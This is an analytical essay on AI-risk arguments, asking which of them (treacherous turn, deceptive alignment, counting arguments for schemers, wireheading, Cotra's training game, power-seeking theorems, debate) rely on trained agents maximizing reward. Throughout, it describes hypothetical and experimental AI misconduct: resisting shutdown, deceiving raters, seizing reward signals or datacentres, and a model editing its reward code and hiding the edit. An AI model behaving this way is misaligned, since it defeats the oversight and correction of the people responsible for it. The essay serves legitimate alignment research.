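The argument assumes that an AI's values will differ from ours in a way that ruins the outcome, and that the AI will have enough power to impose its values. It therefore does not require the AI to maximize reward.

Grace objects that "fragile" here only means that value doesn't survive the complete loss of a component. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face with no nose doesn't look like a typical face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory forgets the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009 people expected to specify values in roughly this way, and that they kept the conclusion after AI had begun to learn from examples. She expects learned values to contain small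 errors instead, and she couldn't describe one that would be catastrophic. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values it was taught, because its real goal could be almost anything.

Her objection is a good reason not to infer "worthless" from "imperfect". But producing a typical face is easier than choosing the best of a vast number of plans, because a wide search tends to find the cases in which a learned standard is wrong. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who criticize the risk arguments, give an example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, given enough plans, the system will choose ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the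 operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They argue from this that searching hard for a high score need not lead to plots against humans. That seems right for this system, but its plan never to perform the surgery is also a fair illustration of Yudkowsky's point.

### Cooperating until it no longer pays

A treacherous turn occurs when an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom's 2012 paper ends with an early version of this idea. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may cooperate as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If destroying humanity would ever yield more, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

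Suppose the trash robot expects to bin 10,000 more pieces of trash if it keeps working for its owners. If it seized control of some factories, it could make and bin 1,000,000 pieces, but if it tried and failed, its owners would switch it off and it would bin none.

- With a 0.5 percent chance of success, an attempt is worth 0.005 × 1,000,000, or 5,000 pieces. The robot cooperates.
- With a 50 percent chance, an attempt is worth 500,000 pieces. The robot turns on its owners.

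The robot's goal is the same in both cases. At a 2 percent chance, an attempt would already be worth 20,000 pieces, but the robot might still wait if it expected better odds later. The numbers would be the same if we replaced pieces of trash with units of reward. A robot that cared only about today's trash would have much less to gain from control of the factories, and the robot with only habits makes no such calculation.

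The argument from deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well to stop training from changing its goal, also doesn't need a reward maximizer. In the standard version the goal is something other than reward, so the argument assumes that training on reward can fail to produce a reward maximizer. It does need an agent that understands it is in training, has a goal that extends beyond the current run, and keeps that goal while it waits to act on it. People disagree most about whether training would produce such an agent.

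### Counting possible schemers

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such agents schemers. In a 2023 report he examined an argument that training will probably produce them. According to the argument, an agent that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now. Most of the possible agents that earn high reward are therefore schemers, so other things being equal, one should expect a schemer.

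Belrose and Pope answer with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. Researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are about 10^430,096,561 ways to answer the full set of problems that get those 992 right, and nearly all of them are wrong on most of the rest. By the logic of counting, the network should have learned one of these wrong ways and failed on new problems, but such networks do learn to add. Networks that fail in this way also exist, and Tom Goldstein and colleagues found some by rewarding poor performance on extra problems. In one of their experiments, ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new cases, although networks with nearby parameter values fitted the training data almost perfectly and did little better than chance on new cases.

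Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that every possibility is equally likely, since the answer it gives depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (May 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and choose a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

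- 1/3, if you choose two random points on the circumference and join them;
- 1/2, if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle;
- 1/4, if you choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

The question has no answer until someone says how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of possible AI goals that are dangerous doesn't determine how often training will produce a dangerous goal. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens reasoning from that share to creationist calculations that living things are too improbable to have evolved.

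Hubinger agreed that nobody should count functions in this way, but denied ever doing so. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* reports his reply that he counts the ways of implementing a function, or the programs that would compute it. For example, suppose that all programs are 100 bits long and that the data points lie on a straight line. A program that draws the line uses 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything, so there are 2^80 such programs. A program that memorizes the points uses 70 bits, which leaves 2^30 programs for each way of behaving elsewhere. Even if there are 2^40 ways of behaving elsewhere, only 2^70 programs memorize, about a thousandth of the number that draw the line. This kind of counting correctly predicts that learners will generalize, so the addition example doesn't refute it.

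It is much less clear that this count favours schemers. Turner replied to Hubinger that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to do the counting, which Hubinger accepts. Turner also said that counts of idealized programs are irrelevant to neural networks. A later commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that the count does favour schemers, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal is stored in a certain place is very short. The commenter added that an agent capable of scheming can score perfectly in training with any goal. Carlsmith calls discussions of simplicity in this area "often problematically vague". He puts more trust in a looser argument, that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope respond that people once felt the same way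 about overfitting.

Belrose and Pope refute the simple counting argument, and the improved version remains unproven. They estimate that the probability of schemers arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. This estimate needs more support, because refuting a reason to expect schemers doesn't show that they won't arise. Belrose and Pope do sketch some reasons to think schemers are unlikely. For example, networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed.

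*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes the middle position that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems. In a comment, the writer points out that most of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The writer adds that nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably yields AIs that don't kill us.

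### Whether training produces lasting goals

The arguments about what an AI will do all depend on it having a lasting goal beyond the task at hand. Grace doubts that AI needs the dangerous kind of goal-directedness to be useful. A utility maximizer consistently takes every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal, so it has a reason to control anything that might help. A useful system doesn't have to go nearly that far. Grace imagines an AI that works to make Walmart profitable by planning strategy and forecasting sales. It doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. Companies might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. She grants that there are pressures towards maximizing, but says nobody has measured whether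 they are strong enough to cause a disaster in the time available.

Belrose and Pope go further and treat talk of goals as a way of summarizing behaviour. They argue that a network learns many habits, which different contexts trigger, and that an observer may then describe the network as pursuing something. Belrose later clarified that they had not meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. That concession limits the force of their view as an objection to the older arguments, because a robot that reliably finds new ways to stay switched on is a problem for its owners whether its goal is a separate component or only a good summary of what it does.

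In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner objects more broadly that people make very specific claims about the internals of future AI systems on very little evidence. One such claim is that training favors goal-pursuing systems because they reduce the loss efficiently. He doubts that this argument provides more than one bit of evidence, which would double the odds of a hypothesis, for example from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100. He concludes that we have no good reason to expect a schemer from scaling up networks that learn to predict text and then adjusting them lightly with human feedback. One commenter who agreed that this was improbable still put the chance at about 5 percent.

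Turner said he was not discussing systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning on the outcomes of varied tasks, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He also worried about people turning AI models into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects, which is dangerous even if the models neither scheme nor maximize reward. Leading models now work as agents on long tasks, so his reassurance covers less of what developers do than it did in March 2024.

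Defenders of the scheming argument had made the same point. One noted that test-takers, job-seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get ahead, so the idea that AI systems might do the same deserves consideration. The reply was that humans already plan towards goals, and whether AI systems will is the question in dispute. This reply was stronger when most training consisted of predicting text. Training on tasks that can't be done without planning gives a direct reason to expect planning, though it doesn't show that the plans will serve a goal that outlasts the task.

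*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible but argues that training, competition and self-modification would not tend to leave one in charge. Such an AI would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and keep wanting paperclips after it realized that the goal was an accident of training. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would not need to do either, so they would tend to win. The essay cites humans as weak evidence, since our ancestors' drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

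The costs may be too small to matter, because a paperclip maximizer can also do science and gather power while they are useful. The author concedes this about behaviour but not about which agents survive in the long run. Omohundro's argument also counts against the essay, since an agent with a goal has a reason to protect it from drifting. And if one AI gained control early, competition might never remove its goal, which the author calls "the real crux". The author would count it as evidence against the essay if self-modifying systems turned out to protect arbitrary inherited goals. Even if the essay is right, it is not very reassuring, because its author expects the winning goal to be more intelligence, not human welfare, and an AI with that goal would still seek resources and try to survive.

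Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the view that training produces alien goals. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their 2025 book, objects that they support this view with an analogy to evolution rather than a theory that data could refute. This criticism is about whether the goals will be bad, and it would apply equally if no one had ever confused reward with a goal.

| Argument | Premises it relies on | Does it need reward maximization? |
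|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | Skill at planning can serve almost any goal | No |
| Instrumental convergence | The agent has a goal about the future and reliably plans for it; survival and resources would help | No |
| Paperclip maximizer, accidental goal | Training misses its target and leaves a stable, unlimited goal; the agent becomes powerful | No |
| Paperclip maximizer, goal trained by reward | The agent wants what its reward measures; the goal is unlimited; the agent becomes powerful | No, but it needs a closely related assumption |
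| Fragility of value | Losing one part of human values can ruin the future; a powerful agent's values will have such a gap | No |
| Treacherous turn | The agent has a lasting goal that conflicts with human interests, understands its situation and expects to grow stronger | No |
| Deceptive alignment | The agent has a goal beyond the current run and knows that training could change it | No; the standard version assumes a different goal |
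| Counting argument for schemers | Many different goals would lead to scheming; training is likely to produce what is numerous | No |

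## Risk arguments that do need a reward maximizer

Some well-known arguments about AI risk fail, or reach a different conclusion, if trained agents don't pursue reward. A writer can take it for granted that they do, argue for it, or suppose it to see what follows. Which of these a writer did is a separate question from whether training produces agents that pursue reward, and someone who assumed it in 2014 without argument could still turn out to be right.

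### Seizing the reward signal

The simplest of these arguments is that a capable learner will wirehead and then defend its access to reward. *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence*, an earlier paper by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, describes the plan that wireheading would ruin. Designers construct a reward signal that expresses how satisfied they are, write an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward, and then make sure that doing the task yields more reward than anything else the agent could do. The last step fails if the agent can take over the signal, because it gets more reward by controlling the signal than by doing the task.

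A robot that presses its own reward button is dangerous because of what it might do to keep pressing. If it did nothing else, it would be useless but harmless. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone disconnects the button. Over the next 1,000 days, the robot can expect about 100 days of reward, but it could expect all 1,000 if it could stop people from ever touching the button. A robot that cared only about today's reward would lose just 1 percent of it, on average, by leaving people alone. So the argument works only if the agent wants reward, cares about reward far into the future, and can win a conflict with its owners.

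Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the argument with an agent that is supposed to earn reward by putting an apricot on a plate. A sufficiently advanced agent could produce the same sensory input in other ways. The article concludes that reward buttons won't work for such agents, and neither will "goals or training updates" that are simple functions of what the agent directly senses. But goals and training updates are different. An agent whose goal is the apricot signal has a reason to look for ways to fake it. If the signal only determines the agent's training updates, the agent may come to want apricots on plates instead, and it would learn to fake the signal only if it happened to do so during training and was rewarded.

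In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treat it as an open question whether capable learners will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. They study when tampering would serve an agent's goals. This is a better starting point than a definition because it lets the answer depend on how people build the agent.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's six assumptions

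Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne give the most explicit version of the wireheading argument in their 2022 paper. In their main example, the agent can't tell at first whether its reward is the number on a box or the number recorded by a camera pointed at the box. They call the first possibility the distal model and the second the proximal model. Their argument from this uncertainty to catastrophe relies on six assumptions.

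| Assumption | What it contributes | An agent that might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It thinks of the proximal model | One that does a narrow task well without working out what earns reward |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty | It sees that finding out which model is right could pay | A deliberately pessimistic agent that Cohen designed |
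| 3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the distal model | It takes the proximal model seriously | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. Testing the models costs little | It runs the test | One that cares only about the near future |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some way to take control of the camera exists | One sealed in a room with its operator while it works |
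| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one, if winning is possible | People fail to stop it | One that is not much more capable than people |

Cohen explained the reasoning on the podcast Hear This Idea. If an agent thinks one model is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, it has no reason to test them. But if it finds the two about equally plausible and will be acting for years, an easy test is worthwhile. The agent could hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, which would show that the proximal model is correct.

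One of the hosts asked whether engineers could prevent this by showing the agent the paper trick in training and telling it that such rewards don't count. Cohen answered that they would need some signal for this, perhaps a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Cohen thought it might be worth investigating whether many such tricks could make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider.

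Another host asked why the agent would take over the world when it could just seal off its surroundings. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" An agent with only a one-in-a-million chance of failing to receive maximum reward for the next million years can still do better by cutting that risk to one in ten million. Unless someone builds in a penalty for using energy and materials, it has no reason to stop there.

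None of the six assumptions explicitly says that the agent wants reward, but the first depends on it, because an agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward only if it is looking for that source. Cohen later said he regretted not making this clearer. One commenter agreed that an advanced agent would think of the proximal model, but not that it would act on it. Similarly, a monk may realize that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about.

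Cohen's defence uses the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must spend its first few plays finding out what earns points and the rest earning them. He concluded that an agent good at a wide range of tasks must be able to optimize reward deliberately, and that it would use this strategy elsewhere because it had worked so well. He thought it wouldn't matter whether the agent had some deeper motive, just as we can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he went. Cohen also denied that people are a counterexample, since we have inborn drives, such as sexual attraction, that we did not learn from reward.

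The video games show that some tasks require an agent to treat a score as evidence of what it should do, but not that the agent will treat its own training signal as the score in everything else it does. Many people play a game for points without wanting to edit the file that stores them. The conclusion of Cohen's argument follows from its assumptions, and someone who accepts them all should be alarmed, but his case that real systems will satisfy the first assumption is incomplete.

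He was much more confident than this. Soon after the paper, he put the chance of catastrophe at 39 percent or more if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, even after giving every route to survival odds he considered generous. Of the 61 percentage points for survival, 48 came from governments or other groups stopping dangerous systems, and only 10 came from the possibility that his assumptions would reliably fail.

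### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra's scenario in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) is closer to how companies train models. An imaginary company, Magma, trains a network called Alex to predict what happens next in many situations, and then trains it by reinforcement learning on human ratings and other measures of performance. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this method is enough to automate scientific research, and that Magma takes only basic precautions against a takeover. The story then runs as follows:

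1. Alex learns that it is a model in training, and comes to understand the people who rate it, including their mistakes.
2. In some cases a dishonest answer earns more than an honest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more by hiding a discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun.
3. Training therefore favours working out what will score highest over straightforward honesty. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
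4. Magma releases a huge number of copies to do research. They work so fast that people lose track of the details and can rate only crude results, such as profits.
5. Copies that want reward can now get more of it by taking control than by pleasing anyone.

Cotra notes that "reward" in the last step is ambiguous. If Alex cares about the number stored in Magma's datacentre, it could seize the datacentre. If it cares about people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing that it has done well, it could show them invented records. She expects a takeover to serve most versions of the goal once Alex is powerful enough. She stresses that in that case training would have generalized well, because Alex would still be doing what it had learned to do. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it with a large negative reward, Alex would mainly learn to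 be more patient.

Cotra argues for reward maximization rather than assuming it by definition. Her reason is that dishonest strategies would outperform honest ones. She also considers an Alex that wants something else, and compares that case to a company trying to rule an advanced alien species. Whatever the aliens want, they would probably be better off without humans choosing which of them continue to exist and rewarding them for changing. Even an Alex that wanted to help people would have had to lie to its raters when lying earned more reward, or training would have pushed it away from helpfulness. Its good behaviour in the laboratory would therefore be weak evidence of what it wanted.

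Without the premise about reward, the argument for a takeover depends on the alien comparison, which works only if Alex has long-term goals that conflict with human control. Alex might instead have learned to be honest about most things and to flatter its raters on subjects where flattery was rewarded, and have no further aim. It would then tell convenient lies but have no reason to seize a datacentre.

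In an online discussion of the scenario, one participant called reward maximization a useful simplification: if an AI that wants reward would take over, then one that wants some correlate of reward is under even less control. Cotra agreed, and described wanting reward as the best case for an AI that acts strategically. Another participant, apparently Richard Ngo, strongly disagreed, because a policy could learn human values. Cotra admitted that "best case" was too simple and that people might get lucky. The concession matters because an AI that misses its training target could be either safer or more dangerous than one that wants reward. The exchange also suggests that Cotra used the premise knowingly, partly to keep the argument short.

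### Theorems about optimal policies

Turner's best-known work before his 2022 essay, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), is a harder case. It concerns Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more reward on average. Turner and his colleagues proved that certain symmetries in the environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, which roughly means staying active and keeping options open.

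In a small example, the trash robot is at a junction where it can let someone switch it off or go into one of three rooms and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes, and each is a different reward function. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms does in the other 18, so the optimal policy avoids the off switch under three-quarters of the reward functions. With 99 rooms, it would do so under 99 percent of them. This happens without anyone giving the robot a survival instinct, because more of the possible outcomes require it to stay on.

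The mathematics is sound, but its relevance to trained robots depends on what the reward function stands for. If it is the reward that engineers use in training, one has to assume that training finds the optimal policy. If the robot never entered the room worth 4 during training, it may settle in the room worth 3, or let itself be switched off if that is worth 3, although the optimal policy would do neither. Turner later wrote that the paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the optimization target, and he added disclaimers to the paper.

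If the function instead represents the robot's own goal, the robot doesn't need to want reward, but it still needs to plan well for whatever it wants. The figure of 18 in 24 is then a share of possible goals. Training doesn't pick goals uniformly at random, so this share can't be treated as a probability without an explanation of how training selects among them.

Turner extended the result in a 2022 sequel, which replaced optimality with what he calls retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its goal, or some other setting, can redirect it towards other outcomes. For each goal that leads the robot to accept being switched off, swapping the values of the outcomes produces goals that send it into each of the three rooms. This still holds if the robot picks the best of a few random plans, or accepts any plan that is good enough. Turner thinks he made his old mistake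 less badly in the sequel, and that the sequel could apply to realistic agents.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by assuming that the agent has learned a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards it received in training. Suppose the robot comes to a new building with an off switch and three rooms, none of which affected its rewards in training. All 24 orders of preference among these four are still compatible with its training, and in 18 of them it avoids the switch. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that incentives to seek power are still likely under some simplifying assumptions. Their version of the argument no longer needs a reward maximizer, but it still has the difficulty with counting arguments.

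Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded examples of reward hacking are harmless and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that with sufficiently advanced capabilities, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe. If they are right, developers have a reason not to build an agent that pursues such an objective. This argument, too, does not establish that a system trained by reinforcement learning will pursue the objective used to train it, or some other fixed objective. A forecast about such a system would need that further assumption.

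### Debate as a safety method

Assuming that trained agents maximize reward can also make a safety proposal look stronger than it is. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides who won. They hoped that a person who couldn't check an answer alone could still judge an argument about it, since each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims.

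In his March 2024 post on weak arguments for AI risk, Turner named debate as a technique that presupposes an AI motivated by its training signal. One commenter disagreed, writing that the theoretical part of the debate paper assumes each debater maximizes its chance of winning, but that one can leave that part out and treat debate as a way to train systems whose work people can't easily rate.

In a further reply, a commenter, apparently Irving, agreed with Turner that the motivation for debate was to model agents as "optimized to increase their reward", and described debate as an attempt to write down a reward function that is harder to hack. But the commenter argued that only capability separates such agents from agents motivated to increase their reward, because a sufficiently strong agent will do better if it has learned procedures that adapt to increase reward in new cases.

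Suppose the judge asks whether an office floor is clean, and one robot says yes. The other can win by lifting the rug to show the trash underneath. If it wins this way, training makes it more likely to lift rugs in future, whatever its motive, so debate can provide training updates without a reward maximizer. But to be assured that the robot will *always* expose hidden trash, we need it to care about winning. Two robots that both preferred to leave the trash there might keep quiet, and the judge would learn nothing. Turner's objection applies to this assurance, not to debate as a training method.

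### Reasons to expect reward-seeking

The strongest general argument for the premise is Christiano's argument that a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will outperform a policy of trying to do the task. Suppose the trash robot also cleans floors, and gets a reward of 1 for each job if the rater thinks the floor is clean. In 50 of every 1,000 jobs, the floor has a stain that can't be removed but can be covered with a rug. Over 1,000 jobs, a robot that just cleans as well as possible gets a total reward of 950, while one that does whatever the rater will like gets 1,000. Over time, the updates should favour the robot that gets more reward.

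They can do so only if the robot tries the rug. A training run of 100,000 jobs gives it 5,000 opportunities. If it tries the rug once in a million opportunities, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of doing so during training. Christiano didn't think this made much difference. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that incomplete exploration would plausibly teach an agent to value the task over reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

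Steven Byrnes gave exploration more weight. After its first few successes, an agent might come to like the idea of finishing the task, the idea of reward, or both, and he thought it was hard to predict which. If it mostly came to like finishing the task and then became smart enough to understand its situation, it could deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. No sensible agent explores everything, since that would include dropping an anvil on its own head. Ngo added that even without deliberately avoiding such experiences, an agent might settle on other goals before training ended. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that reward and the task nearly always diverge slightly. Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward can be outweighed by other influences on learning, such as regularization, which penalizes some solutions during training.

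Another commenter, jacob_cannell, thought it contradictory for an agent to foresee how a reward would change it and avoid the reward for that reason. The commenter argued that an agent able to predict the change could also predict the reward, and that a sensible planner would seek the reward unless something else outweighed it. Turner answered that people knew vices were habit-forming long before they knew that brains have reward circuits. That answer works for an agent that already values something else, but it gives no reason to think that the agent will acquire those other values first.

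The rug example shows a problem with Christiano's argument, because a robot that scores more by covering stains may have learned only to cover stains. Training would favour a general interest in reward over a collection of such tricks mainly when the flaws in the scoring are too varied, or too new, for separate habits to cover. Turner had made a similar point in 2022. He wrote that if training includes many kinds of task, all of them could reinforce thoughts about reward, while each skill is reinforced only by its own task. If an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, for example, its maze-solving skill helps with only one of those tasks, but an interest in reward would be useful in both. He added that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, so this isn't decisive. Still, it does make reward-seeking more likely to come from broad training than from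 training on a single game.

Turner also wrote that he knew of no detailed account of how an agent would come to care mainly about reward, and asked for one. Wei Dai replied with a story in which an agent receives its reward as an input, alongside its other observations. If the agent is curious, it may wonder what this number is and notice that it depends on the agent's own behaviour. Later it may consider whether to try to increase the number. Even if it decides not to, a slight change to the network that reversed this decision would bring more reward, so training would push the network in that direction.

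Dai's story describes a real mechanism that doesn't depend on the meaning of the word "reward". Its first step is a weakness, because standard setups don't usually feed reward to the policy. A commenter discussing Cotra's scenario argued that this makes other goals more likely. An agent can see a gold coin or a finish line when it decides what to do, but the reward doesn't exist yet, so training would tend to build motives around coins and finish lines early on. By the time the agent could predict reward accurately, it would already care about something else and have a reason to keep caring about it. The last step of Dai's story also requires the agent to say yes at least occasionally during training, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

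### What trained models have done

Turner originally answered the worry about early reward-seeking by comparing reward to blue walls. If a robot learns to put trash away in a blue room, nobody expects it to become obsessed with keeping the walls blue, so why expect it to become obsessed with reward? This was a fair question about a robot with no prior knowledge, but it has less force for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about reward and AI systems that seek it, and on very little that would lead it to connect its own success with blue walls.

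That is one reason Turner had come to think reward optimization more likely by December 2025. He also worried about a self-fulfilling stereotype, in which a model that has learned that smart AIs always seek reward, and that regards itself as a smart AI, may act accordingly. And since models follow instructions better than he had expected, he thought a developer could probably get one to prioritize reward just by telling it to. The 2022 argument about timing therefore no longer gives a reason to think that the systems people are most concerned about won't seek reward, though this doesn't establish that they do.

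Turner's figure for Anthropic's tampering experiment, 8 of 33,000 trials, is too low according to Anthropic's 2024 report on the experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could gain reward by flattery or by altering a checklist, and then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent. In 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the edit, and Turner's figure seems to be close to this narrower count. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks made no such edits in 100,000 trials.

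Even 45 falls far short of the reliable preference that Turner's definition of a reward maximizer requires, so the result still supports his forecast for that model. But the comparison with the other model suggests that practice at smaller kinds of cheating can occasionally lead to tampering that the model wasn't trained to do. It's impossible to tell from the counts why the model made the edits. It may have been seeking reward, or continuing a pattern of altering whatever file prevented a good result.

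A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it values reward for its own sake. Turner lists other things a model could mean by writing that it should do something to get higher reward. It might be using "reward" loosely for doing well, repeating how AIs in its training text talk, or seeking reward as a means to some other goal. His essay was about agents that value reward for its own sake. One critic on LessWrong considers it settled that people and language models do optimize reward, and says this is why Claude reward hacks. The critic also complains that Turner's claims cover only a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners. That complaint has some force, but the hacking is poor evidence that models optimize reward, since a model can hard-code the answers to a test for the same variety of reasons that a simulated boat can circle through the same green blocks.

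Turner has said that a published system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would prove him wrong if it met three conditions. It must choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks. It must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. Finally, its developers must not have told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. He made a separate prediction about whether such a result would also appear in a model that had never read about AI, or would turn out to come from reinforcement learning alone.

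The condition about influencing the signal makes this test stricter than his 2022 definition, which concerned only the agent's choices. A model that abandoned its task whenever reward was available elsewhere, but never tampered with or deceived whatever assigned the reward, would be a reward optimizer under that definition but would not count against the prediction. The test is also hard to apply with human raters, because convincing a rater that bad work is good could count either as deceiving the reward process or as completing the task in an unintended way. Much of what Cotra's Alex does in the laboratory could be classified either way.

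Turner separates his forecast from his complaint about definitions. If a laboratory trained a reward optimizer, his forecast would be wrong, but he would still hold that nobody could have inferred the result from the definition of reinforcement learning.
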